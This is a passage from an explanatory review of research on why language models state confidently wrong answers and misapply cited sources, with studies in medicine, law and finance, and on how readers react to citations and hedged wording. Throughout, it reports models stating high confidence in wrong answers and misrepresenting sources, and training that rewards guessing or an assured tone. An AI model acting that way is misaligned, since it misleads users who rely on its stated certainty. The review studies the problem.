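The same objection applies to another part of the study, in which the researchers left the questions and options intact but added warnings that some clinical details might be missing. Average confidence barely moved, and the researchers conclude that models fail to account for signals of uncertainty. But no details were missing and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should have stayed about the same too. The strongest warning did reduce GPT-4o-mini's confident errors, from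 25% to 16%.

*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, some of them specialised for medicine, on Arabic exam questions and their English translations. Higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English.

### Better evidence leaves fewer errors, but they are just as firm

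None of these tests gave the models a source. A radiology study from May 2026 did, which makes it closer to a model answering from retrieved documents. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open models on 200 multiple-choice questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could seriously harm a patient if a doctor acted on them.

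The researchers measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly, with some randomness in the answers, and checking how consistently a model chose the same option. The models did not state their own confidence. An error counts as *dangerous overconfidence* if it could harm a patient and the consistency score is at least 0.80. A model could score highly even if it wrote "possibly" in its answer.

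| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Results of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

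Giving models a short explanation written by a clinician cut dangerous overconfidence by four-fifths, and all 34 models improved. This is a best case because the clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote the explanations, and a search engine can't be guaranteed to return text that helpful.

The searches, which used the online radiology reference Radiopaedia, helped much less. The multi-step search raised accuracy by nearly five points over the question alone but left dangerous overconfidence at 8.0%. Dangerous overconfidence rose in 18 of the 34 models and fell in 14. A team that compared the two search methods by accuracy would choose the multi-step one, and would get a larger number of confident, potentially harmful errors than with a single search.

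The explanations prevented errors but did little to reduce confidence in the errors that remained. About two-thirds of the high-risk errors met the 0.80 threshold with the question alone, compared with about 60% with the clinician's explanation and nearly 80% with the multi-step search. Giving a model a real, relevant source therefore makes a harmful mistake less likely, but users cannot expect the remaining mistakes to look uncertain.

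### Cautious wording without less certainty

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and readers may judge how sure the model is from its tone. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether that tone matches the model's internal uncertainty, using seven open models and five question sets, one of them on legal reasoning.

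A separate model rated the wording of each step of the reasoning from 0, very hesitant, to 1, fully decisive. The researchers then estimated the model's internal confidence in the same step by three methods. One uses the probabilities of the words, another adds information from the model's internal activations, and the third has the model rewrite the step ten times and counts how many versions agree with the original. The match between wording and confidence is

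F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is the decisiveness of the wording and C is the internal confidence. If a step sounds 0.9 decisive and the model's internal confidence is 0.6, F is 0.7. For the two models with full results, the average match on each set of questions was between about 0.65 and 0.79.

How decisively a model worded its answers was also a poor guide to their accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 76% of the legal questions correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.67. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, it answered 6% correctly, with a decisiveness of 0.68.

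Training models to reason made them sound much less certain but changed their internal confidence less. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 fell from 0.80 to 0.46 as phrases of hesitation and self-correction became common, while its internal confidence rose slightly by both methods used for this comparison. For Qwen2.5, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while internal confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.82 by one method and rose slightly by the other. Phrases like "wait, maybe" in such a model's reasoning are therefore weak evidence that its internal confidence is low.

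How closely a model's wording matches its confidence also depends on how that confidence is estimated. Across whole chains of reasoning, the decisiveness of the wording correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from word probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated from agreement among rewritten steps. The decisiveness ratings cover only the model's reasoning, and its final answer may sound much more certain.

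### Newer models in 2026

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that companies publish little about the calibration of their newest models. The evidence therefore comes mainly from small outside tests.

The most detailed study in medicine covers GPT-6 Sol. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) ran the model on four sets of medical questions in September 2026 and describe their results as preliminary. The model was overconfident on all four sets, by 8 to 16 percentage points. On 1,373 exam questions, it was right 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 97%. Its confidence was 90% or more on 180 of its 237 errors (76%).

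GPT-5's calibration was better, and nearly perfect, on the original Indian exam questions, but that test was very different from this one. The right answer to 162 of GPT-6 Sol's questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", and it chose that option only 8.6% of the time. Those questions account for about 148 of its 237 errors and at least half of its confident errors. It answered about 93% of the remaining 1,211 questions correctly. If its confidence was similar on both kinds of question, the gap between its confidence and accuracy on those 1,211 was only about five points.

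Calibration has improved most on exam questions that have an answer. Michael and colleagues found signs of a similar improvement among the earlier models in their life-expectancy test. Expected calibration error averaged 0.04 for models that reason before answering and 0.15 for the others, although some of the reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. Progress is much less evident on questions that nobody can answer.

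Another part of the GPT-6 Sol test is closer to citing a study. The model read 500 biomedical abstracts without their conclusions and answered each research question with yes, no or maybe. It was right 78% of the time, with an average confidence of 92%. The right answer was "maybe" for 55 abstracts, but the model gave that answer for only about a quarter of them. A model that turns inconclusive evidence into a firm yes or no could easily do the same when it cites the paper. However, some of the 14-point gap may reflect reasonable disagreement, since a single human annotator also matched the reference answers only 78% of the time.

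GPT-6 models were also overconfident when judging whether a given text contained hallucinations. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares two of them with *decision models*, which choose among fixed options instead of writing text. The decision models were mildly overconfident, and the GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident. On one type of hallucination, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95. Among the decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model explained 15%. A single overconfidence figure for a model is therefore of little use to someone whose questions differ from those in the test.

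In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents. The models answered 83% to 89% correctly when they had only the relevant documents. When Sánchez hid the same documents among irrelevant ones, accuracy fell to between 68% and 81%, and to as little as 38% on the questions that required the most steps. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

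On an easier quiz about reading charts, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both right 97% of the time. Claude was underconfident, with an average confidence of 89%, and GPT was almost perfectly calibrated at 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 98% confidence but was right only 84% of the time.

Even if a model's average confidence is reasonable, its confidence in each answer may not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested this on a task far from professional work, guessing an author's age from a piece of writing. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across models, so a confidence score was a better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right.

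A model can also be far too confident about questions that no human has answered. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and recorded its stated chance of resolving each one. The average was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Resolving nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the model's forecasts were very poor. Its Brier score was 0.351, and it would have scored about 0.09 by stating 10% every time.

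## Why do models sound certain when the source does not support them?

When a model confidently misapplies a citation, it draws a wrong inference and expresses no doubt about it, and these two errors may have different causes. Researchers have proposed explanations for both, but they tested most of them on factual questions without citations. Some of these explanations fit misapplied citations fairly well, but applying the others is guesswork.

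### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to bluff, as it does students. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

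"I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score whenever p, its chance of being right, is above zero. On 100 questions where a model is 20% sure, it can expect about 20 points if it guesses and none if it admits its doubt. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers reviewed mark answers this way. The tenth gives some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a passable answer that contains errors.

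Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero, so the expected score for answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as two points, but its own formula produces three.) A model that is 80% confident should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one that is 60% confident should decline, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

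A later version of the work reports an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. (With no penalty, the model used the two attempts to choose the better answer instead of declining.)

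Stating the rule also made the models more cautious when they ran without the safeguard. GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly in their ordinary form. If it had lost one point for each wrong answer, its average score would have been 0.05, which implies that it got about 44% wrong and declined only about 7%. When the questions stated that rule, its score rose to 0.18. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

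The experiment shows that ordinary scoring favours models that guess, but not how much of today's guessing comes from developers pursuing those scores. *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary from OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, describes the tests as setting the wrong incentives rather than directly causing the errors.

Neither study examined citations, but the argument easily extends to them. A test that grades only the final answer gives full credit to a true statement that cites an irrelevant case, and no credit to "I found no authority on this point". Kalai and colleagues note that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty when a search finds nothing conclusive.

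The same researchers also explain where a model's wrong guesses come from. A model first learns by imitating a large body of text, and some facts in that text follow no pattern and appear only once. In a simplified mathematical setting, the share of such facts sets a rough minimum for the model's error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, a model that has only been through this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

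The rare-fact argument does not easily explain why models have often invented references, because other texts usually mention published works many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be less reliable than a database at storing titles. The rare-fact argument may better explain why models misread papers, since a paper's title can appear in hundreds of reference lists while a particular finding in it appears almost nowhere else. This is conjecture, because the researchers did not test it.

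### Training that favours assured answers

After learning from text, a chatbot goes through further training that shapes how it responds. In one common method, people compare or rate possible answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the chatbot can score higher by sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

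Human raters seem to prefer answers that sound certain. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously, then asked online workers to look for errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more when the answer was assertive. A separate group's ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. This correlation does not show which influenced the other, since better answers may also sound more assured.

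Some of the tasks in that study involved summarising a news article, and the workers also looked for places where an answer misrepresented its source material. They were less likely to notice these when the answer was assertive. Ratings based on their judgments could therefore reward a model for misreporting a source confidently. In an earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered a rating more than any other fault, while factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less.

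Reward models can learn the preference for confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when the answer was poor. The researchers also found that two small chatbots' stated confidence on common-sense questions varied widely before preference training and was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

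Training can produce overconfidence even without human raters. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trace the problem to the difference between imitating text and earning rewards. As an illustration, suppose that answer A is right in 70% of similar cases and answer B in the other 30%, and let q be the probability that the model gives to A. Training by imitation minimises

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

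which is lowest at q = 0.7, the true rate. Training that gives one point for each right answer maximises

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The model earns the most by always choosing A, so its probabilities move towards certainty although A is wrong 30% of the time. In practice, developers limit how far each round of training can change the model, so it may stop short of complete certainty.

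Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. Imitating correct answers reduced its average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.034. Training by reward and training on pairs of better and worse answers both made its confidence less reliable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a milder result, in which training by reward made models about 3% more accurate than imitation did but left their confidence clustered near certainty, about where it had started. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also argues, based on a mathematical analysis, that overconfidence follows from rewarding whole responses for being correct.

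This explanation is well supported for factual questions, although much of the evidence comes from small models, and the work on human raters and reward models dates from 2023 and 2024. Models trained this way are also not always overconfident. GPT-5, for example, was slightly underconfident on the Indian medical exam questions. None of these researchers measured whether preference training makes a model misapply more citations. The closest evidence is that the workers failed to notice misrepresented articles.

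### Judging one's own answer

A chatbot can become more confident in an answer just because the answer appears in the conversation as its own turn. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They presented each of the four options as either the model's own answer or the user's, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The researchers inserted the "own" answers themselves, so any difference in confidence came from where the answer appeared, not from the model's reasons for choosing it.

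The models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. When they rated their confidence using seven expressions from "very low" to "very high", their expected calibration error (ECE) was on average 0.26 higher for those answers than for the same answers presented as the user's. The paper therefore says that presenting an answer as the user's improves calibration by "up to 26%", which means 26 points on the ECE scale, not a 26% reduction in error. The improvement was 18 points when the models gave percentages instead of words, and 10 points when the researchers used the probability the model gave to the word "true".

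These improvements may exaggerate the value of the technique. Only one of the four options was right, so the model was judging wrong answers three-quarters of the time, and almost anything that lowered its confidence would have improved its calibration. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and still to between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user. On three other sets of questions, the average improvement ranged from 6 to 18 points. On the seven-step scale, the improvement was 44 points for a Qwen model but less than 3 for the largest Llama model. GPT-5.2 improved by 11 points.

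Even when the technique corrects average confidence, it may not show which answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found little difference between the models' confidence in right and wrong options, regardless of who had supplied them. They also conclude that the chat format contributes less to the problem than the training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. When they measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, that training added 13 points of ECE, and the chat format added fewer than 3.

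A study of debates suggests that defending a position can also raise a model's confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models and, after every round, privately asked each side how likely it was to win. The average rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end, although both sides had read their opponent's arguments. In 62% of the debates, both models ended with at least 75% confidence. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that their chance was 50%, their average still rose from 50% to 57%. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65%.

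Neither experiment involved citations. By analogy, a chatbot that has just built a paragraph around a case might too readily confirm that the case supports it. A user can guard against this by starting a new conversation, pasting in the sentence and the cited passage as someone else's work, and asking whether the passage supports the sentence. This takes little effort, but no published test shows how many misapplied citations it would catch.

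### Familiar names

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model declined to answer by default, and that recognising a name could suppress this default. The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the internal features associated with known answers, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

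This mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the specific fact requested. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. Because the model attributed a real paper to the wrong person, the error resembles a misreading more than a fabricated citation.

A well-known case could have the same effect. Lawyers cite *Zubulake* so often that a model may recognise the name and start answering without a reliable record of what appears on page 322. This is conjecture, because the Anthropic researchers studied only one model and did not ask it about the contents of cited sources.

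Familiarity also helps, because a model usually knows more about things it has read about often. The models in Alrajeh's study found the right article far more often for the GDPR than for the less familiar Saudi law. If the conjecture is correct, errors should be most common where a model has often seen a source's name but has seen little of its contents.

### Documents that fall short

A model that searches can also receive documents that are on the right subject but do not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) calls a set of documents *sufficient* if it contains enough information to answer the question. The study found that when the documents were insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Google's open model Gemma answered about 10% of questions incorrectly without any documents, and about 66% with insufficient ones.

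The models also answered some questions correctly when the documents were insufficient, because they could fill gaps with what they had learned in training. Such an answer can be correct and still misapply the document it cites.

*Sufficient Context* is the closest of these experiments to how real sources get misapplied, although it graded the answers and not the citations. It explains why a model answers at all, and a related document then gives the model something plausible to cite.

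The studies of research agents and radiology questions fit this explanation. Agents overstated fewer conclusions when Singha Roy and colleagues gave them the full text of their sources, but the agents also had to match each claim to its evidence, so the extra text may not explain all of the improvement. In the radiology study, explanations that contained the necessary information helped models far more than search results did.

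### Is it the authority of the source?

People often trust a claim more when it comes with a respectable reference, and models might have learned to do the same. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested this with about 110,000 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They showed seven models the claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. Each citation gave an author, a publication and a year, with no text from the source.

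On average, adding any citation increased the errors of all seven models. Attaching invented citations to true claims raised the error rate by 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, the smallest increase, and by 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest. Two models made even more errors on false claims with no citation than on true claims with invented citations. Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42% of the former and 24% of the latter, and DeepSeek on 19% and 16%. Khurana and colleagues report these figures but still describe true claims with invented citations as the worst combination for every model.

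All seven models made more errors on true claims when those claims came with invented citations. This does not look like simple deference to authority, which would lead a model to accept more claims of every kind, and so to make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, invented citations also reduced errors on false claims by about 7 to 14 points, apparently because these models became more likely to reject any claim with a strange reference. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, which fits neither deference nor a general shift toward rejection.

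An invented reference also had about the same effect whether it named an obscure journal or a leading one. Legal claims were the least affected, especially when the citation was also legal. DeepSeek was wrong on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation and 36% with a citation from another field. The benchmark therefore shows that a citation can disturb a model's judgment of a claim, but not that the source's authority is responsible. It also tested citations that a user supplied, whereas a chatbot normally chooses the citations it misapplies.

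An expert's endorsement of a wrong answer can make a model both less accurate and more confident. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding a line below each question that said a person of a certain rank favoured a particular option. Without this hint, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong option, but by 36 when a board-certified physician did. The model's probabilities also became more concentrated on one answer, so it was more confident even though it was wrong more often.

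The effect could be just as large in law. Gemma 3 12B answered 46% of law exam questions correctly without a hint, about 31% when an undergraduate law student endorsed a wrong option, and about 6% when a senior legal counsel did.

Some other results suggest problems with the measurements. Qwen 2.5's accuracy on the law questions rose from 35% to 51% when it was given a *wrong* hint from an undergraduate. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the model write anything first. The accuracy without a hint may therefore understate what some models knew, and the models designed to reason at length may have had no chance to do so.

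These results also seem to conflict with those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that models trusted a user's answer less than their own. But the user in that study only submitted an answer for checking, without vouching for it or claiming any expertise. The two studies are compatible if models discount an anonymous suggestion and give too much weight to an expert's.

An expert's opinion about an exam answer is very different from a court decision or a paper. A model might give a retrieved document too much weight because it names a high court, but neither study tested that. Some deference to rank is correct in law, where a supreme court's ruling overrides a trial court's. Lexis+ AI's mistake about the Eleventh Circuit came from giving too little weight to rank.

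### Old law in the training text

Another explanation applies mainly to rules that have changed. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* set the test for abortion restrictions in 1992, and courts, lawyers and journalists wrote about that test for thirty years before the Supreme Court overruled it. Training data that included this writing would contain many statements of the old rule and relatively few of its replacement.

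If a law has changed but nine in ten passages in the training text state the old rule, learning by imitation would push the model towards giving that rule a 90% probability. This would accurately reflect the training text, but the model would be confidently wrong about the current law. Most of those passages would have been correct when people wrote them, so removing false statements from the training text would not help.

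This is a plausible hypothesis, but outside researchers cannot confirm it for commercial models because the developers do not publish the training text. Researchers can ask such a model about recent changes in the law and count its errors, but the errors could have other causes. The model's training may have ended before the change, its search may have returned an old document, or the new rule may be harder to apply. The Indian contract-law test was too small to confirm or rule out the hypothesis. Lexis+ AI's use of the old abortion test is ambiguous because the tool searched for documents before it answered and may have found an outdated one.

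Some developers publish their training text, including the makers of the Olmo models. Researchers could count how often an old rule and its replacement each appear in that text, then check whether the model's errors correlate with those counts. The result might not hold for a commercial product that was trained on different text and uses a legal database.

### Different causes, different remedies

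Several of these causes may operate in the same answer, but they do not all call for the same remedy.

| Proposed cause | What researchers tested | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reward guessing | Short factual questions | Penalise wrong answers and state the penalty |
| Training rewards assurance or bare correctness | Human ratings, reward models and general questions | Change the rewards |
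| The model judges its own answer | Mostly multiple-choice questions | Present the answer as someone else's |
| A familiar name suppresses "can't answer" | The internal workings of one model | Require the source's text before the model describes it |
| The documents are insufficient | Questions with retrieved documents | Check the documents before answering, then search again or decline |
| A source's authority outweighs its content | Claims with citations, and exam questions with endorsements | Judge the passage without its author or court, then consider rank separately |
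| Older law dominates the training text | Nothing that isolates this cause | Supply the current rule with its date |

Penalizing wrong answers should make a model decline more often when its confidence is low, but it can't correct an outdated rule that the model has no evidence against. Supplying the current rule would correct that error, but not a tendency to use confident wording. Changing the rewards could make the wording more cautious without improving how the model interprets a source, so it might still misapply the same citation while adding "probably".

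Hiding a source's name is useful if the source's familiarity or prestige misleads the model, because the model then has to rely on the passage itself. Hiding names would be harmful as a general rule in law, where the court and date help determine whether a decision applies.

Only developers can change how they train a model or which test scores they try to improve. But a user or the maker of a legal research tool can supply the full text of a source, check whether it is sufficient and ask the model about the claim in a new conversation. If the new conversation alone caught most of the errors, that would suggest the problem lies in how the model evaluates its own answers. If errors persisted until the model received a better document, missing evidence would be the more likely cause.

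## Do citations and confident wording make readers accept errors?

A misapplied citation does little harm if the reader opens the source and notices the problem. Experiments on how people respond to citations and confident wording measure how much people trust an answer, how often they adopt a wrong one, or how much effort they put into checking. These outcomes can move in different directions. For example, a reader might rate an answer as trustworthy because it has links, then open one and reject the answer.

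### Citations raise trust slightly

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 American adults each read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rate them on a seven-point scale for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. The answers came from the AI summaries in Google's search results. People who saw clickable references trusted the answers 0.09 points more than people who saw the same text without references. This effect is very small, though about twice that of telling people the text came from ordinary search rather than AI.

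In some of the answers with references, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. They conclude that references increase trust even when invalid. However, they changed only one link per answer, and only two questions had an irrelevant link, the kind closest to a misapplied citation. The margin of error for those two questions is so wide that the irrelevant link could have cancelled the entire increase in trust from references.

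The experiment also contained an unplanned misapplied citation. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI listed measures that fight deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was one of only three topics on which references significantly raised trust. The answer about vaccines also misreported its source, but references made no significant difference to trust on that topic.

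In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. For some people, the citations were random links taken from other participants' questions. The abstract reports that even these citations raised trust, but the evidence is weak. Trust was only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and a rough calculation from the number and spread of the ratings gives a margin of error of at least 0.2 points.

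Relevant citations scored 0.27 points higher than random ones. Most of this gap probably has a cause other than readers noticing which citations were relevant, such as chance differences between the groups. Each citation appeared only as a number until the reader moved the mouse over it, and readers did this for fewer than a tenth of the answers.

### Links helped some readers reject wrong answers

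A small increase in trust doesn't show that anyone accepted an error, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with three links, an explanation, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages even when the answer was wrong, so this study comes closer than the other two to testing misapplied citations.

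| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence after a wrong answer (1–7) | Opened a link, wrong answers | Time spent, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | – | 53 seconds |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 27.9% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | – | 63 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 22.1% | 86 seconds |

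When Theta gave only a bare answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by six. Adding an explanation instead of links raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When Theta gave an explanation and links, as many chatbots now do, people still accepted more than three-quarters of its wrong answers.

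Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. Some people may have had good reason to feel sure because they opened a page and found the right figure. Others may have felt reassured just because there were links, and the averages don't separate the two groups.

The links would probably help less with a legal or medical question. Theta's questions had short factual answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and readers could check many of the answers against one number on a web page. A court opinion can run to dozens of pages, and even a careful reader can miss an application error.

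Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One from Theta included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these answers less often than with other wrong answers. But an answer that misapplies a citation can be internally consistent, so readers can't rely on finding a contradiction.

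### Longer and firmer answers sound more reliable

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers can tell from an explanation if an answer is right. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read answers without citations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.50. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were right that the explanations didn't convey.

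Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. The size of this error may differ in everyday use, because the researchers selected many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right.

In the second set of experiments, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance. A long paragraph about a misapplied case might reassure readers in the same way, although these experiments did not test that.

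Readers were also less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", whichever model had written it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a stronger effect in a simulated trivia task. People relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those introduced by "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages in the paper's list are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

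### Does hedging make people ignore correct answers?

If readers respond so strongly to wording, a chatbot that hedges too often could lead them to reject correct answers. For example, if a chatbot is right 80% of the time but begins every answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", readers who behaved like those in the trivia task would ignore nearly all of its correct answers.

An early experiment, run in September 2023, had a much better result. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any other resources. Three of the four groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For one of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".

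The group that saw personal hedges agreed with the system on 74.8% of the questions, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. Its accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges and 74.2% for the group that had no AI answers. Personal hedging therefore roughly cancelled the harm done by a system that was wrong half the time, but it didn't make people more accurate than they would have been without AI. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant.

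These figures also help answer the objection that hedging makes people ignore correct answers. With hedging, agreement fell by six points and accuracy rose by nine, which implies that people mainly stopped accepting wrong answers. If agreement with right and wrong answers had fallen equally, accuracy would have stayed the same. The calculation is rough because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, but it gives no sign that people rejected more correct answers.

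Being free to look things up probably made the difference. People who saw personal hedges reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A hedge could therefore prompt people to search and find out whether the answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues found less benefit from honest wording when readers had only their own knowledge and the model's answer to rely on. To estimate the effect, they analysed only the cases in which an explanation's tone happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers were then better at judging which answers were right, but their own final answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

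Hedging can also make people less willing to trust or use a system, even when it improves accuracy. In the medical experiment, people who saw personal hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. Li and Aral found a similar reaction to highlighting doubtful statements in orange and supported ones in green. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, and people spent about five seconds less on each question. These answers had no links that readers could follow to check a highlighted statement they doubted.

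### Few readers open the sources

The strongest argument for citations is that they let readers check an answer, but most readers don't check. In the Theta experiment, people opened a link for between 22% and 28% of the answers that had links, and no more often when the answer was wrong. Even so, when a wrong answer had no explanation, links added about half a minute to the time people spent on it. In Li and Aral's experiment, references added only about six seconds per question.

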